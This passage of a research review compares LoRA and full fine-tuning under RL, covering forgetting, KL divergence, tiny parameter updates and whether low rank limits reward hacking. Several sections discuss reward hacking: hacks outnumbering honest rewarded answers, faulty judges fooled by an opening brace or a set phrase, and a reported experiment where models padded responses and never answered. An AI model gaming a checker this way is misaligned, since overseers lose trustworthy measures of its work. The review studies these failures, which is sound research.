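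The number of intruders also depends on other training choices. Multiplying B by A exaggerates differences in strength among the adapter's directions, and the researchers found far fewer intruders when they froze A and trained only B. Higher learning rates produced more intruders. Setting α to 8 at every rank, instead of twice the rank, led to intruders even at high ranks, and those models forgot more, although they did equally well on the new task.

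### Whether intruder dimensions cause forgetting

When the researchers trained rank-8 adapters on RoBERTa at several learning rates, models with more intruders predicted general text less well (Spearman rank correlation 0.97). In the Llama models, the correlation was 0.59. Neither set of models showed a significant correlation between intruders and accuracy on the new task. Higher learning rates and longer runs increase both intruders and forgetting, so the correlation between them doesn't establish that one causes the other.

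To test for a causal effect, the researchers edited the tuned models without further training. In each matrix they took the strongest intruder, with singular value σ and directions u and v, and multiplied its strength by λ:

W_new = W_tuned + (λ − 1)σuvᵀ

Setting λ to 1 leaves the intruder unchanged, and setting it to 0 removes it. The table shows the effect of halving the intruders in Llama-2-7B (λ = 0.5). Forgetting is the rise in loss on general text that fine-tuning caused.

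| Training data | LoRA rank | Change in new-task score | Change in forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 16 | −6.6% | −40.4% |
| Mathematics | 64 | −4.4% | −22.3% |
| Mathematics | 256 | +1.8% | −25.2% |
| Code | 16 | −0.6% | −24.4% |
| Code | 64 | −3.3% | −8.3% |
| Code | 256 | −1.3% | −10.2% |

Halving the intruders reduced forgetting in every case and usually lowered performance on the new task only slightly. The larger drop at rank 16 on mathematics suggests that a low-rank adapter's strongest directions also carry some of what it has learned.

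This is good evidence that intruders contribute to forgetting, but the control was weak. The researchers shrank an original direction of similar strength and forgetting increased, which is unsurprising because the original directions hold what the model learned in pretraining. A stricter control would shrink the whole adapter until the new-task score fell by the same amount, since this also moves the model back toward its starting point.

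Intruders can accumulate when a model learns several tasks in a row. The researchers trained RoBERTa on six tasks, merging each LoRA adapter into the weights before starting the next. LoRA and full fine-tuning did equally well on the first task, but LoRA then lost performance on earlier tasks faster than full fine-tuning at every rank, and fastest at the lowest ranks. Pandey's experiments on BERT had the opposite result, but in those LoRA had learned much less than full fine-tuning. Low rank may therefore protect a model during one round of training but harm it over several, at least if developers merge each adapter.

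### KL divergence on the new task

Intruder dimensions can't explain why some fully fine-tuned models forget more than others, since these models have almost none. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, looked for a measurement that predicts forgetting under any training method. They trained dozens of copies of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use, with either supervised fine-tuning or GRPO without a KL penalty. They varied the training settings and compared the best trade-offs between new-task performance and forgetting that each method reached. RL improved the new task with almost no loss on six general benchmarks, while models trained with supervised fine-tuning lost old abilities as they gained new ones.

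Shenfeld and colleagues also built a toy task small enough to run hundreds of times. A small network sees a handwritten digit and must name a digit of the same parity, so 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 are all correct answers for a 4. They trained the network on this task and on recognizing clothing, using 500 images for each. They then fine-tuned it on the digits alone and measured how much worse it became at recognizing clothing. In one supervised version, the label was 0 for every even digit and 1 for every odd digit. The RL version rewarded any answer of the right parity.

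The best predictor of forgetting was KL(starting‖tuned), the KL divergence between the starting and tuned models, measured on the new task. This is the reverse of the order used earlier, and it is large when the tuned model almost never gives answers that the starting model often gave. The starting network had learned to spread its answers over all five even digits, so training it to answer 0 every time makes this divergence very large.

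A quadratic function of this divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in the toy task (R² = 0.96) and 71% in the language models. The table compares the divergence with other predictors in the toy task.

| Change measured | R² |
|---|---|
| KL divergence, starting model first | 0.96 |
| KL divergence, tuned model first | 0.93 |
| Total variation between output probabilities | 0.80 |
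| Weights, spectral norm | 0.58 |
| Weights, weighted by the old task's sensitivity | 0.58 |
| Activations, Euclidean distance | 0.55 |
| Weights, sum of absolute changes | 0.34 |

Another experiment by Shenfeld and colleagues supports the idea that forgetting depends more on the final output probabilities than on the algorithm. They drew supervised labels only from the correct digits, with probabilities as close as possible to the starting network's. Training on these labels caused even less forgetting than RL.

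The amount that weights changed predicted forgetting only weakly, which counts against the simplest argument for small updates, that a model forgets less if its weights move less. Some networks forgot little even though their weights moved a long way, and others forgot after only slight changes.

The evidence on rank is less conclusive. Shenfeld and colleagues reject rank as the reason RL forgets less, because both RL and supervised training produced full-rank updates. But since rank did not vary, the experiment could not measure how well rank predicts forgetting. Low rank might still help by limiting KL divergence. *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026) describes earlier work in which LoRA shifted token probabilities less than full fine-tuning during instruction tuning. Full fine-tuning also fitted the new data more closely, so LoRA may have shifted them less partly because it learned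 less.

### Why RL stays close, and why it can still hack

RL might cause less forgetting because it trains on the model's own answers or because it also learns from wrong ones. To separate these explanations, Shenfeld and colleagues tested a form of RL that learns only from correct answers. It caused about as little forgetting as GRPO. A method that used both right and wrong answers from other models behaved like supervised fine-tuning. RL therefore seems to cause less forgetting because it trains on the model's own answers.

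Shenfeld and colleagues also give a theoretical reason. Sampling answers from the starting model and keeping only those with a reward of 1 produces a distribution that preserves the rewarded answers' original proportions. Of all the distributions that always earn the reward, this one has the lowest KL divergence from the starting model (with the new distribution first). They prove that a basic form of RL converges to the closest such distribution the model can represent, under idealized conditions that neural networks generally don't meet.

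The same reasoning suggests that staying close to the original model does not prevent hacking. Suppose a model solves a hard problem honestly in 0.1% of attempts and fools the checker in 1%. If training keeps only rewarded answers, 91% of them are hacks, at a KL divergence of ln(1/0.011), or about 4.5 nats. If the model instead solves the problem honestly in 20% of attempts and still fools the checker in 1%, only about 5% of the rewarded answers are hacks. Staying close favors whichever rewarded behavior was already more common, whether or not it is honest.

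### Where KL divergence predicts less well

*Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2026) also found that RL causes less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning, mainly because it trains on the model's own answers. The study trained Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 8 billion weights on instruction following, general knowledge or number puzzles. After supervised fine-tuning on answers from a larger model, Llama-3.1-8B lost between 27.8 and 38.5 points on other tasks, depending on the training task. With GRPO, it lost 3.4 points after training on instruction following and none after the other two. Removing GRPO's KL penalty made little difference, except when Llama models were trained on instruction following.

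KL divergence predicted forgetting less well here than in *RL's Razor*. Across models, methods and tasks, its correlation with forgetting was 0.52, so a linear fit would explain only about 27% of the variation. The table shows some cases where KL divergence and forgetting did not match.

| Model and new task | Training method | KL divergence | Points lost on other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B, knowledge | Supervised, own correct answers | 39.3 | 34.6 |
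| Llama 1B, knowledge | Supervised, larger model's answers | 48.4 | 28.9 |
| Llama 1B, puzzles | GRPO | 70.6 | −0.6 |
| Qwen 1.5B, knowledge | Supervised, own correct answers | 3.0 | 14.0 |
| Qwen 1.5B, knowledge | Supervised, larger model's answers | 9.2 | 11.9 |

Part of the disagreement may come from pooling different tasks. Chen and colleagues measured KL divergence on each task's own prompts, and the supervised models' values were far higher on number puzzles than on the other tasks. A given value may therefore mean something different on each task. For every task and model where they measured KL divergence, GRPO had both the lowest divergence and the least forgetting. KL divergence still seems useful for comparing RL with supervised training on one task, but a developer can't expect a single limit to prevent forgetting on every task.

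The starting model generated all the "own correct answers" in the table before training began. When Chen and colleagues instead had the current model generate new answers at the start of each pass through the data, supervised fine-tuning caused little or no forgetting, even without restricting the weights.

They also ran a simulation in which a less flexible model forgot more. The target was a probability curve with one peak for old knowledge and another for the new task. A model that could represent only one peak had to move it away from the old knowledge, and under RL it lost 70% of its overlap with the old peak. A model with two adjustable peaks learned the new one under RL and largely kept the old one, but even this model forgot when the new peak was far enough away. The simulation shows that restricting what a model can express doesn't always prevent forgetting, though the comparison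 with LoRA is loose because an adapter adds to a frozen model that can already represent many behaviors.

### Full RL updates are already small

RL may leave most of a model's weights almost unchanged, even when full fine-tuning allows all of them to change. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, compared published models before and after RL or a related method that trains on preferences. Between 68.5% and 96% of the weights had changed by no more than 0.00001, compared with 6% to 15% after supervised fine-tuning. When they repeated two runs and trained only the weights that had changed the first time, the resulting models were nearly identical to those from the original runs and performed at least as well.

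Much of this sparsity seems to come from rounding. The models used bfloat16, a number format with only two or three significant decimal digits. Near 0.02, neighboring bfloat16 values are about 0.00012 apart, so adding 0.00005 to a stored weight of 0.02 leaves it unchanged. When Shenfeld and colleagues repeated training in a more precise format, the sparsity disappeared and performance was the same. *What Broke & Why* (2026) likewise describes RL updates as many tiny shifts spread across the model. It found no weights that changed by more than 1% of the starting weights' standard deviation, with either full fine-tuning or LoRA. The sparsity is therefore better evidence that RL makes small changes than that it selects a special group of weights.

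Mukherjee and colleagues found that these sparse updates had nearly full rank, averaging over 99% of the maximum. Cai, Cao and colleagues (2025) found in *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* that one direction per matrix can reproduce most of the improvement in reasoning. They decomposed the full RL update, kept only its strongest direction, scaled it up to the full update's size, and added it to the starting model. The two findings are compatible because rank counts every direction, however weak. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) notes that Biderman and colleagues' rank figures for supervised updates count only the directions needed to explain 90% of an update's variance.

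On average, Cai and colleagues' single-direction models reached 99.17% of the fully trained models' accuracy. Reaching 99% of the final accuracy is slightly easier than achieving 99% of the improvement from training. In one of their runs, average accuracy rose from 40.6% after a tenth of training to 53.4% at the end. A model with 99% of the final accuracy would have about 96% of that improvement, and a somewhat larger share of the improvement over the whole of training. The pattern did not hold for supervised fine-tuning, which needed more directions and produced updates 10 to 100 times larger.

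### What an imposed restriction adds

In *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR*, Ye, Dang and colleagues (2026) tested whether one direction carries enough of the useful change that the others can be removed during training. They used GRPO on number puzzles and grade-school mathematics, replacing the accumulated update with its strongest direction every ten steps. The training reward was lower than with ordinary GRPO, but test accuracy was almost the same.

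Ye and colleagues conclude that the weaker directions mostly help the model fit its training problems. Of these experiments, theirs comes closest to showing that a restriction removes undesirable reward. But the effect looks like overfitting, since the extra reward didn't carry over to new problems, as it would have with a hack that worked on every problem. There is also no evidence that the model was exploiting a flawed checker.

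The restriction also lowered both models' scores on a safety test. In a separate experiment, Ye and colleagues took models that had finished RL and kept only the strongest direction of each update, again scaled up to the size of the full update. The table shows the results for one model, with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, apparently its starting model, for comparison.

| Test | Before RL | After RL | Strongest direction only |
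|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | 78.7 | 78.2 | 74.6 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 74.6 | 74.3 | 71.2 |
| Harder knowledge and reasoning (MMLU-Pro) | 45.0 | 52.9 | 49.6 |
| Safety | 78.3 | 77.4 | 73.2 |

Ye and colleagues say that the update's weaker directions preserve the model's other abilities. The enlarged direction may instead be damaging those abilities. The starting model scored well on instruction following and safety without any update, so those abilities can't depend on the weaker directions alone. Concentrating the full size of an update in one direction can also create an intruder dimension. Three other models trained purely with RL showed mostly similar losses. A fifth, which had also gone through supervised fine-tuning, improved on three of the four tests.

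It is unclear how far these results apply to LoRA, because restricting rank from the start can lead to a different solution. Ye and colleagues trained rank-1 LoRA adapters and compared them with the strongest direction of the full update. Overall similarity was close to zero, although the output directions matched somewhat better than the input directions.

LoRA makes RL updates even smaller. In *What Broke & Why*, LoRA moved the weights about one-seventh as far as full fine-tuning did and left the embedding and output layers untouched. But weight change is a weak predictor of forgetting, and in Chen and colleagues' experiments, full RL caused little forgetting for LoRA to prevent. On current evidence, LoRA can probably reduce forgetting more in supervised training, where full updates are larger and the answers often come from a source other than the model being trained.

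Researchers can also inspect activations for signs of what a model has been trained on. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) tested three models trained on narrow topics, such as cake baking and drug approval. Both LoRA and full fine-tuning left clearly detectable traces, and those from full fine-tuning were slightly stronger. A small update therefore shouldn't prevent this kind of inspection, although the tested models had not learned reward hacks.

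### Simple features and familiar features

LoRA and full fine-tuning may also learn different things from the same data. *On the Simplicity-Similarity Tradeoff of LoRA and Full Fine-Tuning* (2026) compared the features each method relies on, meaning patterns in the input that help predict the answer. Full fine-tuning favored simple features on every task. LoRA favored features already common in the pretraining data, which the paper calls a similarity bias. *When pre-training hurts LoRA fine-tuning* (2026) mentions an earlier suggestion that LoRA may amplify useful features that the model learned in pretraining but doesn't emphasize enough.

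If these biases carry over to RL, the two methods might learn different hacks. Full fine-tuning would be more likely to learn a simple trick that is rare in ordinary text, such as answering every question with a single opening brace because a faulty judge accepts it. LoRA would be more likely to learn a more complex behavior that is common in ordinary text, such as writing a confident but false justification in the style of a textbook. Neither bias would protect much against flattery or needlessly long answers, since these are both simple and common in pretraining data.

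This is only a prediction. RL may weaken the difference, because a trick that the model rarely produces will be hard to discover even with full fine-tuning. The prediction is also in some tension with the earlier suggestion, drawn from experiments on model size and KL budgets, that tight limits push models toward simple hacks.

Researchers could test whether the similarity bias matters in RL by planting two exploits in a model's behavior, one simple but unusual and the other complex but familiar. Both exploits would need to start at the same frequency and earn the same reward. If the bias matters, LoRA should amplify the familiar exploit more than full fine-tuning does when the two methods reach the same accuracy on the real task.

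## How few parameters reinforcement learning needs to raise reward

A limit on the number of trained parameters can block a reward hack only if learning the hack takes more parameters than the limit allows. Experiments on mathematics suggest that the limit would have to be very low, because RL can substantially raise a model's score by training a few hundred parameters, and sometimes as few as 13.

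### How much information a reward carries

RL may need so few parameters because a score carries little information. If a model writes a 1,000-token solution and a checker marks it right or wrong, the mark supplies at most one bit. Supervised fine-tuning on a demonstration of the same length uses every token. Thinking Machines estimates that the prediction loss on language-model training data is usually about one bit per token, so the demonstration supplies around 1,000 bits.

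Mutual information, the number of bits that one quantity reveals about another, makes the argument more precise. In a basic policy-gradient method (the family of RL algorithms that includes GRPO), each answer changes the weights in proportion to

G = S · A,

where S is the gradient of the answer's log probability and A is the answer's advantage. S depends on the model and on the answer it happened to write, but not on the scorer. Everything the update reveals about the reward function R therefore comes through A, so

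I(G; R) ≤ H(A),

where I is the mutual information, given the training so far, and H(A) is the entropy of the advantage. A pass-or-fail score has an entropy of one bit if half the answers pass, about 0.08 bits if 1% pass, and zero if none do. GRPO computes advantages from a whole group of answers, but k pass-or-fail scores still supply at most k bits between them. A scorer that grades every reasoning step supplies more, so training with it might need a higher rank.

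This bound limits what training can learn about the reward, but it doesn't limit how much the model's behavior can change. Identifying which one of 1,000 equally likely behaviors is rewarded takes only about 10 bits. If that behavior is a hack, identifying it from the scores takes no more bits than identifying an honest method would.

### Reinforcement learning with rank-1 LoRA

Thinking Machines tested the prediction on Llama-3.1-8B, because the Qwen models' pretraining data had already improved their mathematics. It trained the model with LoRA and with full fine-tuning, trying many learning rates for each, on grade-school problems and on MATH, a harder set of competition problems. Even at rank 1, LoRA reached the same peak accuracy as full fine-tuning, within the noise of RL, and it did well over a wider range of learning rates. The MATH run used about 10,000 problems with 32 answers each,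 so the scores supplied at most 320,000 bits, and a rank-1 adapter has about ten times that many parameters.

In a larger experiment with Qwen3-8B, training progressed almost identically with full fine-tuning and with LoRA at several ranks, and the resulting models did similarly well on new competition problems. With both methods, the model learned to backtrack and check its work, and its reasoning grew longer. If rank-1 LoRA raises a sound reward as quickly as full fine-tuning does, a low rank by itself probably won't delay hacking much.

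A low rank can still make RL more stable when the training settings are poor. In *Structure Over Scale*, Kazakov and Javat (2026) trained the same Qwen model on 5,399 very hard problems, using one learning rate for every LoRA rank. Accuracy was 79.3% at ranks 1 and 4 and 73.1% at rank 64, but 4.7% at rank 128 and 2.3% at rank 256. Full fine-tuning trains many more parameters and reached 77.3%, so the number of trained parameters can't explain the collapse. They note that tuning each rank separately could change the rank at which accuracy collapses. The collapsed models also failed the checker, so the low ranks protected against failed training rather than reward hacking.

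### Training 13 parameters

Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, designed a method called TinyLoRA to train far fewer parameters than rank-1 LoRA. It takes the singular value decomposition of each weight matrix and keeps only the r strongest directions, which gives three frozen matrices U, Σ and V. An earlier method, LoRA-XS, adds UΣRVᵀ to the weights and trains the r × r matrix R, so it can only recombine directions that the original matrix already uses strongly. TinyLoRA restricts R further:

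W′ = W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + v₂P₂ + … + v_uP_u)Vᵀ

Each P is a fixed random r × r matrix, and training adjusts only the u numbers in v. The main experiments use r = 2.

Training one number per matrix still means training 560 numbers in Llama-3 70B, which has 80 layers with seven matrices each. TinyLoRA can reduce this number by having several matrices share the same v. With n layers, m matrices per layer, u entries in each v and t matrices sharing it, training adjusts nmu/t numbers. If every matrix shares a single v with one entry, training can only move the model's weights along one randomly chosen line.

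Morris and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 7,500 grade-school problems, using either supervised fine-tuning or GRPO with a reward for exactly matching the correct answer. They tried seven learning rates at each update size and averaged the results over three random seeds.

| Trained parameters | Accuracy after RL | Accuracy after supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 76% |
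| 13 | 91% | 83% |
| 120 | 95% | 84% |

Training a single parameter with RL raised accuracy by about four points. Supervised fine-tuning needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to match RL's performance.

Morris and colleagues suggest that supervised fine-tuning uses up capacity on incidental wording, because nothing in a demonstration marks which features matter. In RL, features unrelated to the reward tend to cancel out over many sampled answers. But the experiment doesn't isolate this cause, since the supervised runs also used answers the model hadn't written. Morris and colleagues say supervised training on the model's own answers might give different results.

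Thirteen 16-bit parameters hold 208 bits. At one bit per answer, three passes through 7,500 problems with four answers each could supply up to 90,000 bits, more than 400 times as many. Most of the improvement therefore took much less information than this upper limit.

The size of the improvement is uncertain. In their results on harder mathematics, Morris and colleagues list the same untrained model at 88.2% on the grade-school test, a figure they took from earlier work. If that baseline is correct, training 13 parameters added only about three points, and the supervised runs made the model worse. RL did better than supervised fine-tuning at the same update size under either baseline.

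Training so few parameters may be enough because the model already has the knowledge and only needs to change its style, for example by writing longer solutions. Differences between models fit this idea. Qwen models generally needed about a tenth as many trained parameters as Llama models to reach the same performance, possibly because Qwen had seen similar problems in pretraining. Llama barely improved with fewer than five trained parameters. Within the Qwen family, larger models needed fewer trained parameters to get close to their best performance.

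A very small update also comes with a guarantee against overfitting. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) uses TinyLoRA to derive guarantees of this kind, and a simpler textbook bound shows how they work. If an update takes b bits to write down and training uses N independent problems, then with 95% probability the pass rate on new problems falls short of the pass rate on the training problems by at most

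√((b ln 2 + ln 20) / 2N).

The bound is about 10 percentage points for 208 bits and 7,500 problems. For a rank-1 adapter with 3 million 16-bit numbers, it is far more than 100 points, so it guarantees nothing. The bound applies to whatever the checker measures, so if the 13-parameter model passes the training problems by exploiting flaws in the checker, the bound implies that it will also pass most new ones, probably in the same way.

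### What the smallest updates miss on harder mathematics

Morris and colleagues also trained three Qwen models on 8,523 harder problems and tested them on six mathematics benchmarks. The table shows average accuracy in percent, with the number of trained parameters in parentheses. The figures for the untrained and fully fine-tuned models come from earlier work whose training recipe Morris and colleagues followed.

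| Model | Untrained | Smallest update | Around 200 parameters | Around 100,000 parameters | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 32.7 | 37.1 (16) | 45.0 (252) | 46.9 (129,024) | 48.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 40.3 | 50.1 (13) | 53.2 (196) | 54.6 (100,352) | 55.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 37.2 | 43.7 (196) | 43.7 (196) | 55.0 (100,352) | 59.5 |

Training 13 parameters gave the 7-billion-weight instruction-tuned model about two thirds of the improvement from full fine-tuning. The smaller model got less than a third of that improvement with 16 parameters, and the mathematics model got less than a third with 196.

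The averages combine tests with very different results. On Minerva, a set of university-level problems, training 13 parameters raised the 7-billion-weight instruction-tuned model's accuracy only from 25.7% to 27.1%, while training 196 raised it to 37.1% and full fine-tuning raised it to 38.6%. The mathematics model solved 20% of the problems from a 2024 competition with 196 parameters, 30% with about 100,000 and 40% with full fine-tuning. That competition has only 30 problems, so each ten-point difference is three problems. Still, the overall pattern suggests that a few parameters can produce the easiest improvements, while some of the rest takes thousands or more.

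### Steering vectors trained by reinforcement learning

Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2025), in *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation*, trained one steering vector for each layer with RL. Llama-3.1-8B needs 32 vectors of 4,096 numbers each, or about 131,000 numbers, far more than the smallest TinyLoRA updates. The reward was 1 for a correct final answer inside a box and 0 otherwise. The table shows percent accuracy on grade-school problems.

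| Model | Untrained | Steering vectors | LoRA, rank 4 | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.6 | 73.8 | 76.5 | 78.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 29.3 | 79.9 | 85.4 | 86.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.1 | 70.4 | 74.2 | 76.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 66.0 | 87.2 | 85.4 | 87.2 |

The vectors achieved at least 88% of full fine-tuning's improvement in every model. Some of that improvement probably came from learning the answer format, since an untrained model that rarely puts its answer in a box scores close to zero whatever its ability.

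Results on MATH varied more. Llama-3.1-8B reached 22.1% with vectors and 27.4% with full fine-tuning, but Qwen2.5-1.5B did better with vectors, at 51.4% against 44.5%. Sinii and colleagues attribute the Qwen result to the regularizing effect of training few parameters. They acknowledge that they tried only a narrow range of training settings, so full fine-tuning may instead have scored lower because it was poorly tuned.

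In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii and colleagues tested such vectors in Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks rose from 14.3% to 42.9% in Qwen, compared with 43.8% for full fine-tuning, and from 11.7% to 25.8% in Llama, compared with 26.4%. The starting figures are low partly because the models chose each token at random according to its probability. When the untrained models always chose the most likely token, Qwen scored 24.8% and Llama 21.5%. For Llama, that change alone gives about two thirds of full fine-tuning's apparent improvement.

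Training a single vector at the Qwen model's last layer gave about half of the full improvement, mainly by making answers begin with the word "To". Adding "To" to the end of each prompt, without training, raised the original model's accuracy by 10 to 11 points, about three quarters of the vector's gain. In Llama, the last-layer vector made "Step" more likely, with a smaller effect. A vector placed one layer earlier in the Qwen model left attention patterns largely unchanged and worked mostly through the feed-forward part of the final layer. This vector made the model more likely to write "calculations" instead of "solution", which may keep it from ending its reasoning too soon.

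Vectors trained on one model often worked in closely related models too. The instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-1.5B improved 94% as much with the base model's vectors as with its own. However, vectors from Qwen2.5-Math-7B made Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct worse.

These models earned their rewards with correct answers, so they weren't reward hacking. But changing an opening word could also exploit a faulty judge, such as one that accepts any answer starting with a certain phrase. A steering vector could probably learn this exploit if the model already used the phrase occasionally.

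Developers might be able to spot the trick by checking which tokens a vector favors, but those tokens can be hard to interpret. At layer 2 of a Llama model trained on grade-school problems, the vector favored programming terms and people's names. Later layers can also change what a vector does.

### Where very small adapters fall behind

Yin, Wu and colleagues (2025) concluded in *Evaluating Parameter Efficient Methods for RLVR* that RL needs a minimum number of trained parameters. (RLVR is RL with verifiable rewards, which come from automatic checks.) They used more than 12 methods to train a 1.5-billion-weight model on about 17,400 mathematics problems, and tested it on six benchmarks.

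| Method | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Untrained | 40.5 |
| Full fine-tuning | 44.9 |
| DoRA, which trains the size and direction of weights separately | 46.6 |
| LoRA, rank 32 | 42.5 |
| LoRA, rank 16 | 43.9 |
| LoRA, rank 1 | 40.5 |
| VeRA, which trains only scaling factors for fixed random matrices | 40.7 |
| IA³, which trains only scaling factors for activations | 22.3 |

Rank-1 LoRA and VeRA produced almost no improvement, which fits the conclusion. IA³ cut accuracy almost in half, which doesn't fit, because a method with too little capacity should leave the model near its starting accuracy. Something else must have gone wrong in that run. PiSSA trains as many parameters as ordinary LoRA but starts from each matrix's strongest directions, and its accuracy fell to 0.2%. Yin and colleagues argue that RL works badly when it has to change those directions, but this can't be the whole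 explanation, because TinyLoRA is confined to them and works well.

Yin and colleagues used one learning rate for every method in their main comparison, whereas Morris and colleagues searched for the best rate at each update size, so poor tuning could account for some of the failures. The starting models also differed. Yin and colleagues used a model that had already learned long reasoning from a stronger model's answers, so it may have had few easy improvements in style left to make. Even full fine-tuning added only 4.4 points.

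LoRA has also done worse than full fine-tuning on tasks other than mathematics. Kazakov and Javat trained Qwen3-8B on logic puzzles, and it solved 11.8% of the test puzzles with rank-8 LoRA and 19.1% with full fine-tuning. QuanTA, an adapter that can make high-rank changes with about 35 million trained parameters, reached 20.6%. LoRA had 22 million, so the gap between the two adapters probably reflects their structure more than their size, although each score comes from a single run. On mathematics, *Tina* reports that LoRA made a 1.5-billion-weight model competitive with other RL-trained models from the same base.

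### Forgetting under RL with small and full updates

Few experiments compare how much a model forgets after small and full RL updates. Shenfeld et al. and Chen et al. found that RL causes less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning, but they didn't compare update sizes. The experiments with TinyLoRA and RL-trained steering vectors tested only mathematics. Those updates could still harm other abilities, since adding a steering vector often makes unrelated answers worse.

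Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, reports one large difference between full fine-tuning and LoRA. After RL on mathematics with full fine-tuning, Qwen3-14B's accuracy on competition problems in its extended reasoning mode fell from 45.8% to 22.2%. After RL with LoRA, it was 46.7%. These are averages over three or four random seeds, and the drop is much too large to be noise. But the runs also differed in numerical precision and length, with 200 steps for full fine-tuning and 100 for LoRA.

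Verma blames the drop on changes to the embedding and output layers, which LoRA left untouched. Repeating the full run with those layers frozen would test this explanation.

*Simple Recipe Works* (2026) found an even larger difference when it used RL to teach a robot-control model a series of manipulation tasks. With LoRA, average success on these tasks rose from about 57% to 81%, and forgetting of earlier tasks averaged 0.3 points. Without LoRA, average success fell to 7%, forgetting averaged 41 points, and success on tasks outside the training set dropped from about 52% to zero. Because the model without LoRA became far worse at the tasks it was practicing, its training had failed, not just caused forgetting, and different settings might have prevented this.

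LoRA alone wasn't enough to protect the robot model from forgetting. When the researchers replaced RL with supervised fine-tuning, forgetting averaged 79 points. They also found that models with a different kind of action output often needed tighter limits, such as a lower LoRA rank, but they didn't study this systematically.

*RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) found severe forgetting when models that handle both images and text learned a varied series of reasoning tasks through RL, whereas earlier RL experiments found little. Small updates may therefore be more useful in some settings than the earlier results suggest, which a matched comparison with larger updates could test.

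### Size limits and flawed rewards

GRPO trains a model to raise whatever score is used as the reward. If training 13 parameters can move a model toward answers that a sound checker accepts, training a similar number can probably move it toward answers that a flawed checker wrongly accepts, provided the model already produces some of those answers. This is an inference, because the mathematics experiments checked answers against known solutions, and such checks are hard to fool.

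A very tight limit could still prevent an update from storing a long answer key. An update of 200 numbers at 16 bits each holds 3,200 bits, so it can store at most about 320 answers of 10 bits each.

But restricting the update might also make training favor simple hacks. Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved less than a third as much with 196 trained parameters as with full fine-tuning, though 196 would probably be enough to make its answers longer. If a flawed reward gave padded answers higher scores, the restricted model might get a larger share of its reward from padding than a fully fine-tuned model would.

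## Reinforcement learning experiments that measure hacking as update size changes

To test whether small updates limit hacking, researchers need a flawed reward, several update sizes and a separate measure of the true reward. Few experiments have all three, and the closest match is a Stanford course project.

### A flawed reward at five LoRA ranks

In *Does LoRA Rank Requirement Scale with Reward Density?*, Gernitis (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on competition mathematics with GRPO. The 54 runs compared full fine-tuning with LoRA at ranks 1, 4, 16, 64 and 256, each with three kinds of reward and three random seeds. In every run, the true reward was accuracy on 100 held-out problems.

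The first reward gave a point for a correct final answer. The second, called distillation, scored each token by how much more likely a larger model was to write it than the model in training. The third used a separate model to score each step of the solution by estimating whether the step was on a path to a correct answer. This scoring model did not have access to the correct answer, and a response could score well without giving any answer.

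The step reward had another flaw, which was that it favored long responses over short ones of the same quality. The program counted every line of text as a step and rescaled the scores so that an average step was worth zero. It then gave each token an advantage equal to the sum of the scores from that point to the end of the response. If every step scores 0.2 above average, the first token of a 5-step response gets an advantage of 1, while the first token of a 40-step response gets 8.

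The table shows average accuracy in percent. The untrained model scored about 37.5%.

| Update | Correct-answer reward, end | Distillation, end | Step reward, peak | Step reward, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA, rank 1 | 55.0 | 42.7 | 46.7 | about 0 |
| LoRA, rank 4 | 46.7 | 40.7 | 50.0 | about 0 |
| LoRA, rank 16 | 52.7 | 45.0 | 45.7 | about 0 |
| LoRA, rank 64 | 53.7 | 44.0 | 48.3 | about 0 |
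| LoRA, rank 256 | 54.7 | 43.0 | 51.0 | about 0 |
| Full fine-tuning | 55.3 | 42.0 | 48.3 | about 0 |

With the step reward, accuracy rose for the first 20 to 40 training steps at every update size. The responses then grew to the 1,536-token limit. By the end, the models wrote line after line of reasoning and never gave an answer, so accuracy fell to about zero. A rank-1 adapter learned this behavior as thoroughly as full fine-tuning did.

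Low rank did not detectably improve the trade-off either, since the peak accuracy reached before the hack took over shows no trend with rank. Stopping any of these runs at its peak would have kept a gain of roughly ten points, but no choice of rank kept that gain. Gernitis reports the timing of the collapse as an average over all 18 runs with this reward, so low rank could still have delayed it slightly. Every run also included a KL penalty, which did not prevent the collapse.

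Unstable training was partly responsible for the failure. The spread of the advantages reached about 9 with the step reward but was 1 or less with the other two rewards. Gernitis likens this to multiplying the learning rate by nine. The spike came at step 28 on average, while responses were still fairly short, and accuracy collapsed around step 79. Gernitis thinks the oversized updates pushed the models toward the length hack. The effect of rank might be clearer with a flawed reward that did not also destabilize training.

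The experiment was also limited to one small model and one subject, and its test of 100 problems has a margin of about five points. The way the program divided responses into steps made the hack unusually easy, and Gernitis notes that a better method or a length penalty might reveal an effect of rank. A model also needs to learn very little new information to write more lines, so a capacity limit was unlikely to block the hack. The result provides little evidence about hacks that require a long sequence of unfamiliar actions.

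The experiment also tested the idea that a reward carrying more information needs a higher rank. Distillation scores every token, yet rank 1 worked as well as full fine-tuning. This may be because the model already had most of the skill. Before training, it solved 53.5% of problems at least once in four attempts, close to the share that the models trained on correct answers later solved in one attempt.

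### Whether high-rank LoRA collapses because of hacking

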